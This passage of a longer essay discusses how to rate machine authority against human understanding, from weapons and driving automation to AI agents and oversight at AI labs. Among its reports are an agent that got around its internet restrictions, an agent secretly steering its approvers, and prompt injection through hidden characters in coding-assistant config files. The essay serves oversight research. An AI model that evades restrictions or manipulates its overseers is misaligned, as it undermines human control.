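| No | No | Give the machine less authority |

If an operator can understand and predict a machine, the machine's current level of authority is usually acceptable, as long as the operator has time to use any veto that safety depends on. This may no longer be true after a software update or a move to a new site.

If the operator can predict a machine without understanding it, nobody knows in which conditions the predictions will be right. Further tests can show where they fail. The analyst who knows how the machine performs at dusk should also test it in fog, in snow and against camouflage.

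If the operator understands a machine but cannot predict it, the remedy depends on what makes it unpredictable. When the cause is the surroundings, the designer or commander can narrow the operating conditions. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why some existing weapons have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. They have simple target profiles and stay in one place, so the operator knows roughly where they will use force. The operator is also beside them and can see when the situation changes. A loitering munition has a simple target profile too, but it covers a much wider area out of its operator's sight. A smaller search area and a shorter flight would reduce the number of things it could hit.

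When the surprise comes from missing information about the machine's state, as with flight 214's autothrottle, a better display may be enough.

If the operator can neither predict nor understand a machine that acts unless the operator vetoes it, a designer can restrict it to acting only with the operator's approval, or to giving advice. But having to click "accept" adds little safety if the operator has no independent information to check the advice against.

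### Can testing replace understanding?

Some writers would see no problem with a machine that people can predict but not understand. Alex John London makes this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and no one can yet fully explain lithium's effect on mood. Medicine also has a long record of plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. London argues that testing a program's accuracy on a specified task matters more than being able to explain its answers.

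Requiring explanations could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose an opaque program finds 95 of every 100 tumours and the best program that physicians can understand finds 90. A hospital that chose the second for its explanations would miss five more tumours per hundred, unless the explanations helped physicians find at least five more themselves. The experiments on reliance give little reason to assume that they would.

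The main reply is that test results apply only to conditions like those tested. If a program makes no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, in cases like those. But suppose that 1% of the cases in actual use are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, and that the program gets half of these wrong. Those errors alone would give it an overall error rate of 0.5%, five times the limit estimated from the tests.

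Schraagen makes the same point about military machines, quoting a warning that designers can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. He notes that companies tested self-driving cars mostly in sunny California and Arizona. War is harder because opponents change the conditions on purpose, and armies can gather little realistic data in peacetime. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

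The reply does not show that understanding is always necessary. A hospital that uses the same scanner on similar patients, and learns within months which diagnoses were wrong, can rely largely on tests as long as it keeps checking. Understanding is more valuable when conditions change quickly, errors take years to discover, or a single error would be disastrous. Even then, understanding mostly helps people decide what to test next, because an explanation of how a machine works can be as wrong as the theories that London criticises.

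Even a reliable system may also fail to satisfy a legal duty. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as making this distinction if nobody can explain its outcome. Someone who has to justify a decision to a court, or to a rejected loan applicant, needs reasons as well as a low error rate.

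### Meaningful human control

People who want to go beyond a formal veto often ask for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how people use weapons today and identified three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
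- Designers have made and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that control over its use is effective.

None of these requires a person to approve each shot. A ship's crew could meet all three with an automatic gun if they knew what its profile covered and switched it on only when no friendly aircraft were near. A weapon with the 20-second veto would fail the first because its operator could not make an informed decision in time, even if the screen showed all the necessary information.

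Schraagen also looks for control before the weapon acts. He distinguishes *platform autonomy*, the weapon's ability to select and attack targets, from *mission autonomy*, which concerns what the weapon should do and within which limits. Hundreds of people may help set those limits over months, so a rater who looks only at the moment of firing will miss most of the human decisions. On this view, even a loitering munition is under human control, because people programmed its target profile.

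This is true only if the people who set the limits know what those limits include. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, wants a ban on systems that their operators cannot effectively understand. It says a commander should know what falls within the target profile, including objects nobody intends to hit, and how the weapon will operate in its surroundings, but does not need to be a programmer. A rater could test this by showing the commander pictures of trucks, buses and ambulances and asking which the weapon would attack.

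In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account that also covers civilian machines. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) summarises its two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system always responds to human reasons to act or not to act. *Tracing* means that at least one person, such as a driver or designer, fully understands the system's real capabilities and willingly accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

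A system can meet the tracking condition without waiting for commands. For example, a delivery robot tracks its owner's reasons if it stops for a child without being told to. The crew of flight 214 had good reason to keep their speed up, but the autothrottle did not respond because it was in HOLD, so the system failed to track their reasons.

Tracing is less demanding than it first appears, because it requires knowing only what a machine can and cannot do. The analyst who knew exactly when the vehicle network failed would come close to meeting this requirement, even without being able to follow the network's calculations. But nobody fully knows the capabilities of a large neural network, so a literal reading would rule out many machines in daily use. It is more practical to ask whether the person understands the machine well enough for their decisions.

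The phrase "at least one person" also allows someone who cannot intervene to meet the tracing condition. An engineer at Boeing who understood HOLD and accepted responsibility for it would have met the condition, but could not have pushed the thrust levers forward. A rater should therefore name the person who understands the machine and the person who can change what it does, and check that they are the same person or can talk to each other in time.

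### What rising automation asks of drivers

Heikoop and colleagues worked out what a driver has to be able to do at each SAE level of driving automation. They divided this into skills, which people use without thinking; rules, which they follow consciously; and knowledge, which they need to respond to unfamiliar situations. Their baseline was a driver who had just passed a European driving test. They took 128 skills from test standards, 254 rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and 65 items of knowledge from documents on advanced driving courses. They then estimated how many of these a driver would still need as the car did more of the driving.

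| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The driver needs slightly fewer skills than before but 16 more items of knowledge, including how to work with the system, which tasks belong to the driver, and when it is safe to do something else. Driver assistance therefore makes some of the job harder, and a driving test that covers only ordinary cars does not prepare people for it.

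Level 3 has a more serious problem. The car does all the driving under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over. If those conditions cover most roads, the driver routinely uses as few as 43 of the 128 skills, mostly for preparations like checking the tyres and oil. In an emergency, the driver may suddenly need any of the other 85 after months without practice. Heikoop and colleagues call the expectation that drivers can do this "misplaced".

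The numbers are rough, because checking the oil counts as much as an emergency stop and some entries are inferences made where there was no research. Nobody measured how drivers behaved. But the general pattern fits the 2014 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, in which people tended to take over less well after a breakdown as the degree of automation rose.

Heikoop and colleagues suggest that designers or control room operators may be better placed than drivers to be responsible for highly automated cars. This makes sense for decisions made in advance, such as where the car may drive, but it doesn't solve takeovers, because a remote operator who gets a call for help also needs time to understand and check the situation.

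### Rules that link authority to understanding

Regulators have begun to write rules on both automation and interpretability, but they join the two in different ways.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI that assists people as Level 1, and AI that works in a team with them and can make decisions under their oversight as Level 2. EASA (2026) added Level 3, "advanced automation", in Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, on which it invited comments until August 12, 2026. The human user of a Level 3 system may be remote or not present at all. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the level depends on the system's authority, and that the system's effect on safety also helps determine how much assurance it needs.

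EASA treats explanation as a requirement separate from the level, so two programs with the same authority get the same level even if only one is opaque. In a summary of its approach for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA calls for a degree of explanation that suits the safety and operational context. In Issue 02 of its guidance, it also tells applicants to decide when an explanation should appear, taking into account how urgent the situation is. EASA adds in the summary that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person needs a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover.

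The guidance is not binding, but EASA is turning it into regulation. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

Two articles of the AI Act matter most here, and both apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

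- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or stop it.

Article 14 therefore combines understanding and authority in a single duty, so a stop button alone does not satisfy it. But the Article sets no minimum time for a decision and does not explicitly require anyone to test whether the overseers can understand the system and intervene. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment also delayed the high-risk duties. For uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, they moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, they moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

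The AI Act does not apply to military systems. The US Department of Defense has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon can fit this definition even if its operator can override it. The directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

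The US government prefers "judgment" to "control" because it thinks "control" could imply constant human input. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish *direct control*, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from *indirect control*, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. The directive relies mainly on indirect control, through rigorous testing of hardware and software, realistic trials and training. It also has an element of direct control, because a weapon that cannot complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions must either stop or request further input. This protects people only if the weapon can detect that it has departed from those intentions. Fong's robot had the same limitation, since it requested help only when it was uncertain.

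International rules are less settled. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, its group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its use. These limits narrow the conditions a weapon operates in, which can make its effects easier to predict even if people don't understand its software.

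The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. States gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

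The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people and on unpredictable ones, which it described in 2021 as weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban on unpredictable weapons goes further than the other rules because it would make interpretability a condition for using a weapon at all. But states would have to agree on what "sufficiently" means. A loitering munition's effects might be predictable enough over an empty sea but not over a city, so a ban on types of weapon would probably need to refer to the conditions of use as well.

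The hypothetical weapon in the third row, which attacks after 20 seconds unless someone stops it, shows how the rules differ in practice.

| Rules | How they would treat the system | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | Probably Level 2, because the program decides under human oversight; the operator's role is not workable | How much time is enough |
| EU AI Act, if high-risk | The operator can stop it but cannot interpret its output properly in time, so it probably fails Article 14 | How to show that oversight is effective |
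| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous, despite the veto | Which level of human judgement is "appropriate" |
| Weapons convention | No specific binding rule yet | Whether an instrument will be binding, and what it will require |

None of these rules sets a time, so an organisation has to set its own. It could test trained operators on realistic cases, including cases from the busiest hour, and require them to finish at least 95% of their checks before the machine acts and to reject a stated share of the wrong proposals. If the operators fail, the organisation should stop counting the veto as a safeguard until it has changed the countdown, the display or the machine's authority and retested the operators.

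## Rating an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. A chatbot asked about a software fault replies with advice, whereas an agent can open the files, change the code and run the tests. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the leading companies define the term differently. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic stresses that the language model controls its own steps and use of tools. Under either definition, the user sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, so a user may know exactly what an agent is for but have little idea what it will do.

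### Scales made for agents

Researchers have proposed several scales for agents since 2025. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each level after the user's role. It defines "autonomy" as how far developers have designed the agent to work without its user, which is a level of automation, not technical autonomy.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
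|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests actions | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works, and asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but asks when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Approve, refuse, or supply something like a password |
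| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

Developers can build all five versions from the same model and tools, so Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. If a user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI, a level 3 agent might ask what the report should contain, while a level 4 agent would choose a format and ask only for a yes or no. Feng and colleagues also separate the level from *agency*, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

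This scale leaves interpretability out. The user can read the agent's plan at level 4 and its logs at level 5, but no level depends on whether the user understands them. One argument for level 5 even makes a lack of understanding a reason to give the agent more authority, because involving users who can't follow complex information may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. This is reasonable if someone has shown that the agent does better alone, or if it works in a sealed environment where its mistakes can't affect anyone. Otherwise, giving the agent more authority removes a person who might have noticed that something was wrong.

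Feng and colleagues suggest rating an agent by first giving it a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the tasks with increasing help from a user until it reaches that rate. The least help it needed determines its level. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5, even if nobody could have predicted any of its steps.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of its goals, and the range of its tasks. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 2 for range of tasks and a 4 on the other three. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets a 4 for goal complexity and a 3 on the other three.

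These profiles help to judge how much harm an agent could do, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assume that agents at the lower levels are interpretable. They say that agents with restricted autonomy may need only periodic review because their actions are predictable. Yet the autothrottle of flight 214 surprised the crew, even though it would be at level 1 for autonomy because it did a single job while they handled the rest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss interpretability directly only for agents with complex goals, where techniques for examining a model's internal workings might help people check what it is doing.

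In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) present the scale that comes closest to rating interpretability. They read an agent's code instead of running the agent, which is cheaper and avoids accidents during the test. They score what the agent can do, where it runs, how freely its parts interact, how often it consults a person, and its "observability". For observability, an agent counts as less autonomous if users get a dashboard or explanations, more autonomous if there are only logs, and most autonomous if there are no logs.

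This includes a rating of transparency in a rating of autonomy. If a developer removed the dashboard, the agent would be rated "more autonomous" without having any more authority. Levels 7 to 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale mix authority and information in the same way.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight of the applications could run arbitrary code, and seven were rated as never consulting the user. All ten kept at least some logs. Agreement between the raters was 0.64 overall but only 0.47 on observability, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters had trouble distinguishing logs that help developers find faults from information that is meaningful to users. The code can show what an agent records, but finding out whether users understand those records requires asking them.

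### Separating permission from ability

Two proposals from 2026 add a second axis for what an agent is able to do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, combine Feng and colleagues' levels with five levels of agency:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It has safe internal tools.
3. It can read outside sources.
4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts.
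5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

Safin and Balta argue that an agent should be able to do less as it becomes more autonomous, because people have fewer chances to correct it. For example, an agent that reads new laws and posts summaries on an internal page can run almost unsupervised, but if an agent updates official records, a person should start each step.

They also describe two ways to bring a person in. A *checkpoint* stops the agent at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. With *escalation*, the agent stops when it assesses that it cannot continue reliably. Escalation saves time but, like the requests for help from Fong's robot, it fails when the machine is confidently wrong. Only a checkpoint will stop the agent in that case, and the person there still has to recognise the error.

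*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates both what an agent can do and what the company allows it to do, each from 1 to 5. One of the company's agents answers engineers' questions about oil field operations. It can complete tasks (capability 3), but the company only lets it give advice (permission 2). Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and once a piece of equipment is down a well, engineers cannot undo a mistake about its size.

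Another agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out whole repairs (4), but works under supervision (3) because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues justify letting it act at all by pointing out that people can verify its results and that its chains of reasoning are short and easy to break down. Traceability therefore influenced the decision, but neither scale measures it, so another reviewer could apply both correctly without considering it.

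Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) combines Feng and colleagues' levels with 12 dimensions of risk, including whether the agent has a memory and whether people can reverse its actions. None of the 12 concerns how well people can understand the agent. A single high score puts an agent in the top risk tier, so that averaging cannot hide a serious risk. But long-term memory alone counts as a high score, so an agent that remembers only its user's preferred date format would be in the same tier as one that moves money.

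### A coding agent on two axes

None of these scales measures whether people can follow the steps an agent takes or whether it would act the same way if given the same task again, so a rater still needs Simmler and Frischknecht's four questions. A coding agent, for example, might have the function of repairing faults that customers report in a company's software. It reads the report, searches the code and the web, edits files, runs the tests and deploys the repair. Then it tells a developer what it did.

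The agent's level of automation is 4, because it decides and acts before it reports. If the developer set the agent to ask before each repair, the level would fall to 2, even with the same model and tools. The report should include the list of changes from the software that stores the code, because the model's summary may leave something out.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone follow the path from input to output? | Only partly, so no | Logs show each file, command and search, but not why the model chose this repair |
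| Does the same input always lead to the same output? | No | The model picks its words partly at random, and search results change |
| Does it learn from experience? | No without a memory, yes with one | The model stays fixed in use, but saved notes can affect later repairs |
| Can it widen its own input? | Yes | It can search the web |

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people a partial view of why they act as they do. This view can get worse from one model to the next. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of its model GPT-6 Astra had decreased.

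The agent's level of technical autonomy depends on its memory and its web search:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Level 3 | No level |
| Memory | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The agent does not fit the scale if it has web search but no memory. The order of the levels implies that a machine learns before it can look for new data by itself, but an ordinary product can combine a search tool with a language model that does not learn during use.

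The two makeshift methods for machines without a level don't help much. Counting features gives this agent a 4, the same as an agent with memory but no web search. Taking the lowest level that covers all its features gives it a 5, and switching on its memory would not change that rating.

The top level is also too broad. An agent with web search that saves three notes about the company's coding style gets a 5, the same as one that rewrites its own instructions after every repair.

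A higher level of automation doesn't always make an agent harder for its developer to predict. If the agent's memory is a text file that the developer can read and edit, a note to run every test before each repair could make the agent more predictable. A memory that the developer never looks at could make it less predictable, especially if the memory preserves a mistake or an attacker's instruction.

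Besides asking whether an agent can look for more input, a rater should ask who can write to the material it already reads. As Liu and colleagues recount, the firm Pillar Security disclosed in 2025 that attackers could manipulate two coding assistants, Copilot and Cursor, by putting hidden characters in configuration files. An agent without web search can still read such a file.

For this agent, the four answers are much more informative than the level of automation. The developer can learn from them which records to keep, why one successful trial is not enough, and what would change if someone switched on the memory. The answers don't show how well the developer can predict the agent's repairs, and the experiments on people's predictions of language models give little reason to assume that reading the agent's explanations would be enough to predict them.

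### Who does the work

Some AI companies now publish figures on how much of their work agents do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) explains that the index uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude leads a task (level 4) when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and over 90% of the work was at that level or higher. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

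Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may be too high or too low. But even an accurate index would show only who does the work. Two companies could both report 26%, even if researchers at one can predict what their agents will try and researchers at the other approve results they cannot follow. At the second company, the label "AI leads" would overstate people's role, because the agent is in charge if nobody can actually supervise it. To be sure that a task belongs at level 4 rather than level 5, a rater has to know something about how well the supervisors understand the agent.

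An average can also hide areas where agents lead all the work. Suppose a laboratory has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. It might lead two or three tasks in every line, so that people are closely involved in all of them, or it might lead every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

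They wrote their paper for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, and they use "handoff" for the process by which companies delegate AI research and development to agents. They divide it into the work itself, review and decisions. Companies have nearly handed off the work itself. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Review is moving quickly to automated monitors. Companies have handed off decisions least, and people still set the general direction and decide, for example, whether to release a model.

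People still approve the results when Claude leads, so the rise to 26% does not show that companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and deployment, although the paper's summary presents it as evidence of this. The rise does make it more important to find out how well people judge what they approve.

### How people supervise agents

Pistillo and colleagues estimate how much of agents' activity people review for safety. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of these, or one in every one or two million. The estimate covers only this type of review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Researchers also see what agents produce when they use it, so people may still look at some of the rest.

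People may have little time to review an agent's work. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, a researcher who spent half of an eight-hour day on review would have about 42 minutes for each agent workday. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

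People can also misjudge the quality of what they accept. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed it was more secure. Current agents are far more capable than that assistant and might write safer code, but developers would not necessarily be better at spotting the faults that remain.

Companies have a strong incentive to remove approvals. According to Anthropic, Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, doubling the agent's speed would save only 10 minutes, while removing all the waiting would save 80. The real saving may be smaller, because someone who runs several sessions at once can work on one while another waits. Still, as the agent gets faster, the time a person takes to check its work becomes a larger share of the total.

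Even a person who notices a problem may be slow to stop it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another 2.5 hours. A faster alarm would have saved little time. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags, a review team that handled 50 a week would need almost two years to get through them, although a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

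Ordinary users have a more basic difficulty understanding agents. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and others in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and others hesitated to give an instruction because they didn't know how much the agent would do in response. The participants had the authority to start and direct an agent but couldn't predict it well enough to do so confidently.

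An agent can also influence the person who is supposed to approve its work. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their agent had secretly been assigned to favour 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen that option without the agent.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a better test: plant flawed proposals among an agent's real ones and measure the share that people override, which gives a correct rejection rate on the job. Airport security already tests screeners this way, with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to their live X-ray pictures. By November 2026, no AI company had published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such a test would probably overstate their performance somewhat, because people who suspect a test tend to be more careful.

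### What to record

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that a new tool or environment should invalidate the certificate. A two-axis rating should expire for the same reasons, and also when someone turns on the agent's memory or replaces the model. The entries below are for the coding agent without memory. The rater should leave the last two blank until someone has run tests with the developers who will supervise the agent.

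| What to record | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Function, version and settings | Repairs reported faults; model version and tools listed; web search on, memory off |
| Level of automation | 4; acts first and then informs the developer |
| Actions that people cannot easily undo | Any repair that deletes or alters customers' data |
| The four answers on technical autonomy | Partly traceable; output varies; does not learn; widens its input; fits no level |
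| Who can trace it, and from what | The developer can trace its actions from logs and the list of changes; nobody can fully trace its choice of repair |
| How well its supervisors predict it | Share of repairs, and separately of failures, that they foresee |
| How well they catch its errors | Share of planted flaws that they reject, and the time they take to stop the agent |
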